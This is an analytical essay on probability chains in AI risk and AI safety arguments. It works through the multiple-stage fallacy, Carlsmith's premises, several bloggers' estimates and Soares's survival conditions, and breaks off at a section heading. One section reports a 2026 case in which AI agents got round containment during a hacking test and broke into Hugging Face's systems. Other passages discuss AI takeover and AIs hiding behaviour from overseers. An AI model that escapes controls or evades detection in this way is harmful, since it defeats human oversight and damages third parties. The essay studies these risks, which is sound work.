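# Do long chains of reasoning weaken AI safety arguments as much as AI risk arguments?

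## How long arguments lose confidence, and what the multiple-stage fallacy is

When an argument depends on several uncertain steps, we should usually be less confident in its conclusion than in any one step. If there are ten steps, each 95% likely to be true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. We call this loss of confidence the chain-length penalty.

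Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps works the same way whether the conclusion is "AI will cause a catastrophe" or "this AI system is safe." Critics use this loss of confidence to challenge warnings of catastrophe, by counting the things that would all have to go wrong. Defenders often answer that catastrophe can come about in many ways, any one of which would be enough. Arguments for safety have steps too, and how much confidence they lose depends on how those steps combine as well as on how many there are.

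### Risk, safety and survival arguments

A risk argument concludes that AI will, or well may, cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a model example with six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform people at tasks that bring power.
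2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

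Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones hold, and arrived at about 5% for all six in 2021, then more than 10% a year later. These probabilities are low if the argument is meant to show that something will happen, but quite high if it is meant to show only that it well may. Not every risk argument multiplies probabilities along a single chain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rejects a single multiplication of capability, autonomy, access and other factors, because different factors matter in different pathways.

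A safety argument concludes that a given AI system, or its deployment, is safe enough. Its most developed form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries later adopted them, and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases tend to argue, at the moment of release, that testers found nothing wrong. They think a proper case would follow the system from design through training and use to retirement. Such a case would probably contain many more claims, though some would back one another up rather than add new requirements.

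A survival argument is much broader than a safety case for one model. It concludes that humanity will avoid catastrophe, meaning destruction or permanent disempowerment by AI, as powerful AI is developed, so it has to cover every developer, system and year. A sound safety case for one model supports at most a small part of that conclusion. The probabilities of catastrophe and of avoiding it add up to 100%, so an argument against one is an argument for the other. This relationship doesn't hold between catastrophe and the safety of a single system, because that system can be perfectly safe while a different one causes the catastrophe.

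### The arithmetic of a chain

The 60% at the start comes from the chain rule of probability. For three steps it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The factor for B is the probability of B if A turns out to be true, which may be far from the probability B seems to have today. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. Each toss, taken alone, has a 50% chance of landing heads. Multiplying ten of those figures gives a run of ten heads a probability of about one in a thousand. The correct probability is 50%, because the first head shows that the coin has two heads, which makes every later factor 100%.

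People often have a view on how likely each step is by itself but no clear view on how the steps depend on one another. Even then, the chance that all the steps are true cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely step. It also cannot be lower than 100% minus the sum of each step's chance of being false.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, shows why with two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, lying lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. The length of each match represents the probability of one claim, and the length of their overlap represents the probability that both claims are true. The matches must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit in the box, and they can overlap by at most 0.8, the length of the shorter match. To add a third claim, one treats the overlap as a single match and repeats the process.

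If some steps together entail a conclusion, the conclusion is at least as probable as all the steps being true together. The doubt in the conclusion is therefore at most the sum of the doubts in the steps. If two premises are each 99% probable, a conclusion that follows from them is at least 98% probable. Edgington also shows that a conclusion can be false even when each of its many premises is almost certain. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, "this ticket will lose" is almost certain for every ticket, but "all the tickets will lose" is false.

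The two limits, with the figure for independent steps between them, look like this for a few chains:

| Steps, each judged separately | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Four at 90% | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| Ten at 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| Six at 50% | 0% | 1.6% | 50% |

Four steps at 90% reach the bottom figure of 60% when their failures never coincide, so that each step uses up its own separate tenth of the possibilities. They reach 90% when they stand or fall together. For steps that are each quite likely, the independent figure lies close to the floor, so finding out that the steps are linked will more often raise the total than lower it. (For backup protections, links of this kind do the opposite, because the backups then fail together.)

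The number of steps alone is also a poor measure of the penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) works through an argument with four premises, p, q, r and s, whose conclusion is "p, and either q or r". The doubts are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, which add up to 9/11, so the plain rule of adding them guarantees the conclusion a probability of only 2/11. The conclusion does not depend on s, and dropping it brings the total doubt down to 5/11. The conclusion also still holds if either q or r is false, as long as the other is true. A refined version of the rule, which the logician Ernest Adams helped to develop, therefore counts each of those two doubts at half weight. This lowers the limit to 3/11, a third of the plain sum. When the conclusion needs every premise, no general rule can improve on the plain sum, because the encyclopedia gives a theorem that,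 for consistent premises, some pattern of dependence makes the doubts add up in full.

### "All of these" and "any of these"

People who argue about AI risk often sort events into conjunctive ones, which need every one of several things to be true, and disjunctive ones, which need only one. The sorting depends on which side of the event one describes. If a village floods only when the dam, the levee and the pumps all fail, then it stays dry when any one of them holds. "All of these must fail" and "any of these suffices" describe the same situation, once from the side of the flood and once from the side of the dry village. Logicians call the general equivalence De Morgan's law:

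not (A and B and C) = (not A) or (not B) or (not C)

So denying a conjunctive claim means asserting a disjunctive one, that at least one of its parts is false. If the probability that ten steps are all true is 60%, the probability that at least one is false is 40%.

Carlsmith's six premises must all be true for catastrophe to happen by the route he describes. Critch and Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by whether anyone intended it and, if so, who. This gives five pathways: the outcome could be intended by a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself, or by no one. Any one pathway would be enough, so, as they point out, human survival logically requires preventing all five. As an illustration, if humanity had a 90% chance of avoiding each pathway,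 its chance of avoiding all five would be between 50% and 90%, and 59% if the pathways were independent.

The same person can describe one outcome either as a list of alternatives or as a list of requirements. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of predicting that Mary will buy something at the supermarket. The alternatives are that she is hungry, is thirsty or needs a coffee machine, and the requirements are that she has money, needs something and finds the shop open. A reader replied that the choice is a false one, since any claim of this type can be written as alternatives that each have several requirements, or as requirements that can each be met in several ways. The post also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who observed in 2011 that one can reword any prediction to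 sound as if it depends on endlessly many conditions all being met. Carlsmith warns of the reverse problem, that stating an argument in few premises may obscure how much it requires.

The supermarket example still shows that shared requirements matter. If the shop is closed, it does not matter how many reasons Mary has to go. The post argues that the many supposed routes to AI catastrophe likewise share assumptions, above all that AI will improve itself explosively, so the probability of catastrophe by any of these routes can be no higher than the probability that those assumptions are true. The arithmetic is right, but the post does not settle whether all the routes depend on explosive self-improvement. Carlsmith's argument, for one, puts little weight on it.

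### Where the charge of fallacy comes from

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, lists Silver's six stages as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

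By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. By Silver's figures, he had a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put it at 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, considered this a clear case of what he named the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an event look unlikely by splitting it into many stages and multiplying middling probabilities. He had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating a detailed story as more probable than one of its own parts, and Yudkowsky complained that people invoke it to make almost anything seem improbable. He attributed the multiple-stage fallacy to three errors.

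**People can update too little on earlier stages.** Each factor in the chain rule is the probability of a stage given that the earlier stages happened. Yudkowsky suspected that when Silver estimated Trump's chance of collecting delegates in spring 2016, he pictured Trump as he looked in August 2015, not a Trump who had already won in several states. He thought that knowing the rule doesn't fix this, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they live through one.

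**Ignoring other routes.** An event may happen without all the listed stages. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case, but the later Arbital article gives an example from it. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight Silver had predicted as the sixth never happened.

People are reluctant to give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Suppose an event is really 90% likely and somebody divides it into ten stages. Each stage then needs a probability of about 99% for the total to come to 90%. A cautious person who never goes above 95% will end up with about 60% at most, and one who never goes above 80% will end up with about 11% at most. Yudkowsky thought that people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this mistake, and that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages.

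The Trump case is suggestive evidence for all this, but weaker than it first looks. Besides knowing that four stages were over, traders in March had seen the margins and the state of Trump's rivals, so only some of the gap between 25% and 74% reflects a failure to think conditionally. The original 2% may not have been foolish either. If Trump had about a 40% chance at each of the first four stages and a 74% chance of passing the last two together, the total was right and only its division among the stages was wrong. Arbital similarly places the likely error in the figures for the later stages. Silver judged the forecast more harshly. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, relates that Silver admitted in a May 2016 postmortem that he had not built a real statistical model, and said the starting figure should have been 10 to 12%. Six equal stages give that result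 at about 69% each. Silver also had not used 50% per stage throughout. Fortune (2016) reported odds of 12 or 13% in early January, when four remaining stages at 50% would have implied 6%.

### Kaufman's reply, and what the charge can target

Yudkowsky's other example was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive people frozen after death. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that each probability in the estimate already assumed that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong. Kaufman also saw only one main route to revival, scanning the brain and simulating it, and gave the obvious alternative, repairing the body, less than a 0.1% chance. Finally, Kaufman had a motive to reach a high estimate, because Kaufman had wanted cryonics to work, had set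 a threshold before doing the calculation, and would have signed up if the result had exceeded it.

Kaufman conceded some points. An early version of the estimate had many categories for "other" problems, which together implied a 75% chance of failure, and a later version corrected this. The more serious concession was that imagining several stages as already passed is very hard, and that this is a reason to take such predictions "way less seriously". A reader's comment below Yudkowsky's text shows how this difficulty can mislead even a careful estimator. The reader calculated that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that would also make the technology for revival more likely. To condition properly, Kaufman would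 have had to reason this way through some thirty estimates.

Kaufman argued that, in general, listing stages forces people to think a plan through and protects them from the usual optimism about plans. Kaufman's example was the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of people will pass each stage on the way to buying something. Kaufman wrote that such estimates do a lot better than a single guess at the final rate. The example is fair but favors the method, because a business can count how many people pass each stage, and nobody can do that for an event that happens once. Kaufman also asked for more cases, successes as well as failures, since Yudkowsky had offered only two. The comments under Yudkowsky's text add a little evidence, a secondhand recollection that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

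Yudkowsky advised against the whole style of reasoning, which goes further than the three errors can justify. The chain rule guarantees that the product of correct conditional probabilities is exactly the probability that every stage happens, however many stages there are. To show that a particular multiplication misleads, a critic has to find a probability that someone failed to condition on the earlier stages or pulled toward the middle of the range, or a stage that the outcome doesn't need. The length of the list is only a reason to look for these errors.

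The same mistakes can also push an estimate up. Suppose someone lists ten routes to an outcome, treats them as independent, and gives each a 5% chance because they are unwilling to go lower. They will estimate about a 40% chance that at least one route succeeds. If they should have given each route 0.5%, the total should have been about 5%.

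## The view that catastrophe is the long chain

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe often grant that each part of the story could happen, but object to how many parts it has. Someone has to build AI far more capable than people, its goals have to come out wrong, attempts to correct them have to fail, people have to be unable to stop it in time, and it has to be able to win. Anyone unsure about several of these should doubt the whole story a good deal more, and humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of them is false. A reader of *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, an essay by the AI researcher Max Harms, made the point with De Morgan's law: the argument for doom is mostly conjunctive, so the argument against it is mostly disjunctive.

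### Five chances to escape

Harms was answering a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, will kill everyone if anybody builds it with anything like current methods. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, put the chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with ours) will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviewed the same book and counted three open questions. Bentham's Bulldog counted five stages, and gave humanity a chance of escape at each. Harms restated them in words that the blogger accepted, roughly as follows:

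1. Nobody ever builds AI that could plausibly seize power (10%).
2. If somebody does, ordinary training makes nearly all such AI safe enough (70%).
3. If it doesn't, researchers find better methods in time, and developers use them (70%).
4. If those fail too, people catch the AI doing something frightening, shut it down and ban it worldwide (60%).
5. If that fails, the AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

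Catastrophe needs all five escapes to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog gave reasons for each figure. Training pushes AI toward behavior people like, and researchers can rerun a model in the same situation repeatedly to see what changes its behavior. AI may itself do much of the research on alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend. Before an AI can take over, it must pass through a period when it has similar desires but less ability, and he would be very surprised if nothing alarming happened then. For the last stage, he argued that intelligence alone may not be enough, because the mathematician John von Neumann was perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived and could not have conquered the world. He still called a risk of 2.6% insane and wanted the world to do far more about it.

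He also knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier escapes had failed, and still didn't find the next failure close to certain. He contrasted this with Silver's forecast, where if Trump passed the first few stages, he was very likely to pass the rest. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

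The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Chance of escape | Bentham's Bulldog | Gloomier | Gloomier still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Ordinary training works | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Better methods work | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| A near miss leads to a shutdown | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI cannot win | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of catastrophe** | **2.6%** | **12%** | **29%** |

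Every figure in the middle column is within 20 points of his, yet the resulting risk is over four times as high. Most of his optimism comes from the two alignment stages, which together cut the risk to about an eleventh of what it would otherwise be. The other three together cut it to a bit under a third.

Having five stages does not by itself make catastrophe unlikely. He calculated that if things have a 90% chance of going wrong at every stage, catastrophe is still 59% likely. The number of stages is a stronger argument against near certainty, because being 95% sure of catastrophe requires being about 99% sure, on average, that each of the five escapes will fail. That was his main objection to the book, and it is much easier to defend than the 2.6% figure.

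### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith used the same method while being more worried. These are his 2021 figures for the six premises, shortened here, about the years up to 2070:

| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
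| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Several of his doubts resemble the blogger's escapes. He expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, and he expected companies to have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar accident. He estimated that much damage at about six Hurricane Katrinas, which he thought was still very far from disempowering everyone.

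Carlsmith was unsure of his numbers. His low and high guesses for the premises gave overall estimates of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. Their close agreement is mild evidence at best, because Carlsmith says he could defend anything from 1% to 40%.

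In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to above 10%. Small increases in several premises are enough to double the total. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% brings it above 10%, though none of them moves by more than 12 points. The first two premises also look much more likely to be true in 2026 than they did in 2021, now that AI agents can make plans and carry them out over many steps. Treating both as certain and leaving the rest unchanged also gives about 10%.

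Carlsmith tested for the fallacy by writing a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He also restated both versions as lists of ways for things to go well. The six-premise version then gives chances of escape of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, and has the same form as the blogger's five stages.

This was more a consistency check than a new estimate. Carlsmith had deliberately made the versions agree, and he admitted that they probably do little to reduce bias, especially since he was by then used to thinking in terms of six premises. A better test would give the short version to people who had never seen the long one.

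His other answer is more persuasive. Even if one way of estimating is open to bias, another may not be better, and some events do require many things to happen. Carlsmith even thought it might be worth splitting his premises further to expose conjunctions still hidden in them.

Carlsmith also doubted the picture as a whole, in a way that no list of premises captures. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways nobody discussing them had considered. Many people who find the arguments hard to fault but still don't believe them probably feel something similar. This doubt is hard to quantify, though Carlsmith tried to allow for it in his estimate.

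### Many objections, each sufficient

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the commentator Richard Hanania treats the escapes as parallel objections rather than as steps in a sequence. He says that skeptics only have to be right once. If ten objections to the doom story each have a 20% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so the skeptics' case can be strong even if every argument in it is weak.

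Hanania lists eight objections, with probabilities that he cheerfully says he made up:

- Being smarter brings sharply diminishing returns (25%).
- Alignment turns out to be fairly trivial (30%).
- AI will not seek power unless somebody programs it to (25%).
- AI will simply be benevolent (10%).
- AI will find it useful to bargain with us and keep us around (10%).
- Powerful AIs will hold one another in check (10%).
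- AI research will stagnate indefinitely (35%).
- We are mistaken about what "intelligence" is (35%).

If these are independent, the chance that all eight are wrong is 12%. Hanania then allows a 40% chance that nothing could prevent the disaster and a 40% chance that politics would block any solution, which leaves a 4% chance of a disaster we can do something about. His estimate of the disaster itself is still 12%, before any reduction for objections he hasn't thought of.

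Bentham's Bulldog gives the chance of each escape assuming the earlier ones have failed. Hanania doesn't, so multiplying his probabilities works only if the objections are independent, and he concedes that some overlap. For example, alignment could be trivial because AI never seeks power unless told to, and the doubts about diminishing returns and about the nature of intelligence are closely related. Dropping the 25% objection from each of these pairs raises the chance of doom from 12% to 22%. If all eight objections overlapped as much as their probabilities allow, it would be 65%. Hanania replies that there are more ways to split the objections than to merge them. But splitting an objection gives no new reason to believe it, so the probability should change only if the finer list includes something the original figure missed.

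Some of the objections also aren't sufficient to rule out catastrophe. Even if AI has no desire for power unless somebody programs it in, somebody might do that. Hanania himself says that rival AIs could create dangers for humanity as well as opportunities.

One reader answered that the same trick proves the opposite. If you list enough ways in which AI could kill us and give each a modest probability, it becomes almost certain that one of them will. Hanania's essay does contain a reason for treating the two lists differently, since it puts the burden of proof on the side with the elaborate story. That may settle who has to do the arguing, but it doesn't show whether the objections overlap, and most of the 12% depends on whether they do.

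### Harms on the form of the argument

Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and shares much of the book's pessimism. He grants that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that Bentham's Bulldog avoided the most obvious mistakes. But he objects that a person can say "this is conditional on the earlier stages" without actually conditioning on them.

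He saw a sign of this in the blogger's remark that "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty about many steps. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out. To show what goes wrong, Harms imagined asking whether humanity survives superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027 if it survived 2026, and so on for a hundred years. Someone who knows nothing specific about 2093 might think a 99% chance of survival is reasonable for that year. Using that figure for every year gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. The overall estimate can therefore depend entirely on a generic figure that seems modest for a single link.

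Harms is right that a general track record is the wrong one to use for the later steps in a chain. For better alignment methods, for example, the relevant cases are those where the usual methods have just failed on a very capable system, and we have no record of such cases. But the blogger also argued for each of his figures separately, so this objection removes only one of his reasons for them.

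Harms's best evidence of faulty conditioning comes from the alignment stages. Bentham's Bulldog expects better methods to work partly because reinforcement learning can steer AI by rewarding some behavior and discouraging the rest. But by the stage where better methods are considered, this kind of training has already failed. He also cites catching an AI scheming, and Harms answers that this doesn't repair the AI. It may frighten people into stopping, but the estimate already counts that under other stages.

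Harms also conceded that he should have checked what the blogger meant by "RLHF". He had taken it literally, as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A reader of his essay argued that the blogger meant standard alignment methods in general. That broader reading makes the 70% for ordinary training easier to defend. It also makes the double counting worse, because if ordinary training fails, more of the methods that are supposed to save us will already have failed.

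An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this can matter. Suppose alignment is either easy, so that each of the two stages has a 95% chance of working, or hard, so that each has a 45% chance, and we think the two equally likely. Considered separately, each stage has a 70% chance of working. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that better methods work drops to about 49%. Using 49% instead of 70% for the second stage in the blogger's estimate raises the total from 2.6% to 4.4%. The estimate needs no correction if his second 70% already allowed for the failure of ordinary training, but only he could know whether it did, and he may not know either.

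Harms suggests merging the two stages and asking how likely alignment is to work out one way or another. This is a useful check, because a 70% chance of success at each stage implies a 91% chance overall. Someone who accepts 70% for each stage but would give only 75% for the merged question would get a 7.2% total chance of catastrophe rather than 2.6%.

The blogger's first stage gives a 10% chance that such AI is never built, which includes the chance of a global ban. Harms points out that the book's claim is about what happens if somebody does build it, and that its authors want a ban. It is therefore odd to count a ban as a reason to doubt them. Removing this stage raises the blogger's estimate of catastrophe to 2.9%, and also removing the later stage in which people shut AI down after a scare raises it to 7.2%. Both stages belong in an estimate of whether humanity will survive, but 7.2%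 is the better figure to debate when the question is whether the book is right about the technology.

**Whether AI could win.** Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an AI might need experiments it couldn't hide or weapons it couldn't afford. Harms replies that by this point in the chain the AI already exists and nobody has managed to stop it, so it may not need to hide, and it would probably have money, allies and access to laboratories. Harms conditions the way one should, by considering what the world would look like if the earlier escapes had all failed, but he doesn't show that 20% is too high.

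The stages leave out other routes to catastrophe. People might use a well-behaved superintelligence to do something horrific. If attack is much easier than defense, a single power-hungry AI might hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others are safe. People might also lose control gradually, by being outcompeted or by giving up more and more of what makes them human to keep up. Harms adds the routes nobody has thought of.

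Bentham's Bulldog agreed about misuse and put the risk from it at about 8%. His total estimate of the chance of losing the future to AI is therefore around 10%, and the 2.6% that people quote is the smaller part of it. Harms recognized this but still thought the stages gave too little weight to gradual loss of control.

He would replace all five stages with two: we might not build it, and if we do, it might be fine. This leaves fewer places to miscount, but "it might be fine" covers easy alignment, hard-won alignment and AI that never manages to outcompete us, which are what people disagree about. The two-stage version seems better as a check on the long version than as a substitute. The blogger's own figures imply about a 97% chance that AI would be fine if we built it, and Harms thinks anyone above 95% is overconfident or uninformed.

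### Do near misses lead to a shutdown?

The shutdown stage is the easiest to compare with events. Harms says this escape from catastrophe also requires a chain of five steps: the AI has to be frightening, people have to notice, they have to band together to stop it, they have to win, and they then have to ban an existing technology more or less permanently. Using the blogger's own arithmetic, Harms calculates that five steps at 80% each give a probability of about a third, well below 60%.

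The history of nuclear power gives both sides some support. Bentham's Bulldog points to Chernobyl, after which countries gave up nuclear power although the risks were low. Carlsmith also cites nuclear accidents, which contributed to a large decline in nuclear power in countries like the United States. Harms replies, with heavy sarcasm, that the world never shut all its plants and is still building new ones. He expects governments to respond to a frightening incident by closing civilian projects and racing one another with government projects.

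A relevant case emerged in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, its models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a test of their hacking ability. They broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It described the break-in as an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the test.

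People noticed, but not quickly. According to OpenAI, the agents began communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) dates their first probing of Hugging Face to May 13. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on July 21 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026).

The official response started at once and was still growing in December. A day after the announcement, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported calls for renewed regulation. By July 23, the White House was "monitoring" the matter, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). In early August, the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to *15 states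 put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026).

In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking, among other things, documents on safety incidents (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). On December 4 Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month.

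OpenAI meanwhile announced tighter security, more monitoring, more alignment work and a stronger process for handling incidents. Cross reports that it also slowed its research, though the article is weak evidence for that. This response is well beyond indifference but far short of a worldwide ban, so the first two of Harms's five requirements have been met and the third has barely begun.

Bentham's Bulldog could fairly say that the July incident was too small to count. When Harms asked him for the smallest event that would count as a warning, he suggested an AI's first murder or a long-running criminal enterprise. Nobody died in the July incident, and the agents were trying to do well on a test. His 60% is also conditional on every alignment method having failed, and one break-in doesn't show that they all have.

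How far the case should move him depends on how likely he thought a shutdown was. Suppose he had thought that, in a world where near misses do lead to shutdowns, an incident of this size had a 10% chance of causing a shutdown by December. Seeing none should then lower his 60% to about 57%. If he had thought the chance was 50%, his 60% should fall to about 43%, and his total would rise from 2.6% to 3.7%. Even if the stage offered no protection, the total would be 6.5%.

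The break-in may matter more for the other stages. Carlsmith had listed escapes from contained environments and unauthorized access to resources among the warnings that should make people "sit up straight", because they are evidence of how well alignment methods work. Lowering the blogger's figure for ordinary training from 70% to 60% would raise his total to 3.5%, about as much as a harsh reading of the official response would.

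The incident also gives some support to his belief that AI will alarm people before it can take over. Carlsmith thought such warnings might become rarer as systems improve, since a more capable AI can better predict what people will catch. He also worried that developers would correct the behavior they had seen without fixing its cause. If several years passed after July 2026 without another such incident, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the repairs had worked or the agents had become better at avoiding detection.

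## The view that survival is the long chain

Bentham's Bulldog gave humanity five chances to avoid catastrophe, any one of which would be enough. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks humanity has to pass a series of tests, and he expects it to fail at least one. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) wrote that people kept asking how he could be so sure humanity would "thread a needle" to reach catastrophe. He thinks most possible outcomes are ruin instead, and only a narrow range lead to survival.

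He put the chance that misalignment causes ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He left out misuse because he thinks that if humanity gets past everything else, the people in charge will probably be reasonable enough to keep the remaining risks moderate.

### The conditions for survival

Soares's conditions concern AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Some are about the state of the world:

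- There is a way of deploying AGI that would prevent the world's destruction, using only abilities that people can realistically align in early systems.
- At least one leading organization knows of such a strategy and accepts it.
- At least one leading organization has time to build AGI, align it and deploy it. This very likely means that nobody else can build AGI for several years, or that everyone who can is cautious and friendly.
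- No government blunders in a way that stops such a group.

Others are about the technical work:

- People who see alignment as their job have a central part in how developers build AGI.
- They notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it.
- They work on the problems productively.
- Different people's work adds up, or the problems need few steps done in sequence, or the teams have a lot of time.
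- They do much of the work before there is an AGI to study, or the world holds off deploying misaligned AGI until they finish.

The rest are about the organizations that get there first:

- Their teams care about alignment in the right way. Soares rules out people who think it is enough to raise an AGI with kindness.
- Their management can tell real solutions from fake ones, despite technical disagreements and enormous time pressure.
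- People inside notice the warning signs, and they may need a lot of standing to get anyone to act.
- The team does not split up and spread the technology.
- It does not leak the technology during development.
- It does not leak its insights earlier either, because a bigger lead could mean having three years to work out alignment instead of six months.

Soares calls ruin disjunctive because, if humanity needs all fifteen conditions to survive, failing to meet any one of them brings ruin. If the conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 3.5%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Harms works, takes a similar view in *The Problem*, which calls human extinction the default outcome unless governments halt development.

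### What the 90% depends on

Soares calls his list of things that "need to go right" a toy model, not a set of strict requirements, and says that some conditions trade off against others. A good enough technical solution, for instance, might make up for a badly run team or poor global coordination. Several conditions can also be met in more than one way. The list assumes that humanity faces an alignment problem under time pressure, but humanity might avoid that by first learning to copy human brains into computers.

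He also gives no probability for any condition, so the 90% does not come from multiplying them. He accepts that multiplying would be a mistake, because the conditions tend to hold or fail together. A civilization that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. He concludes that however many more problems he lists, his estimate of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

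To see how this works, suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity turns out to be competent, and that a competent humanity has a 98% chance of meeting each condition. It then has a 74% chance of meeting all fifteen, so the overall chance of survival is about 7%. An incompetent humanity with a 50% chance at each condition adds almost nothing. Doubling the list to thirty conditions lowers survival only to about 5%, but raising the chance of competence from 10% to 30% lifts it to 22%. (The floor is a bit lower than Soares suggests, since a competent humanity could still fail.)

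So his conclusion depends much less on the length of the list than on his low opinion of humanity's competence. His main evidence is the US government's response to COVID, when it banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. He adds that most work on aligning AGI came from his own small community. This is a reason for pessimism, but one pandemic is weak evidence for a figure above 90%, and different agencies would probably handle dangerous AI.

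Soares has a plausible explanation for why other people are more hopeful. He thinks technical people and policy people each know that their own side is in a bad state but imagine that the other side has things under control. If he is right, people will overestimate the chances of meeting the conditions they know least about.

An earlier exchange with Carlsmith also suggests that the argument's structure matters less than the probabilities put into it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) objected that Carlsmith treated the conditions for survival as alternatives, when all of them are required. He thought that anyone with a conjunctive account of catastrophe should compare it with a conjunctive account of survival. But he also put his own numbers into Carlsmith's three-premise version and got 85% × 95% × 95%, or 77%, where Carlsmith had got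 5%. Both used the same chain, so its form cannot explain the gap, though Soares could still say that the form had led Carlsmith to choose lower numbers.

### Does each failure lead to ruin?

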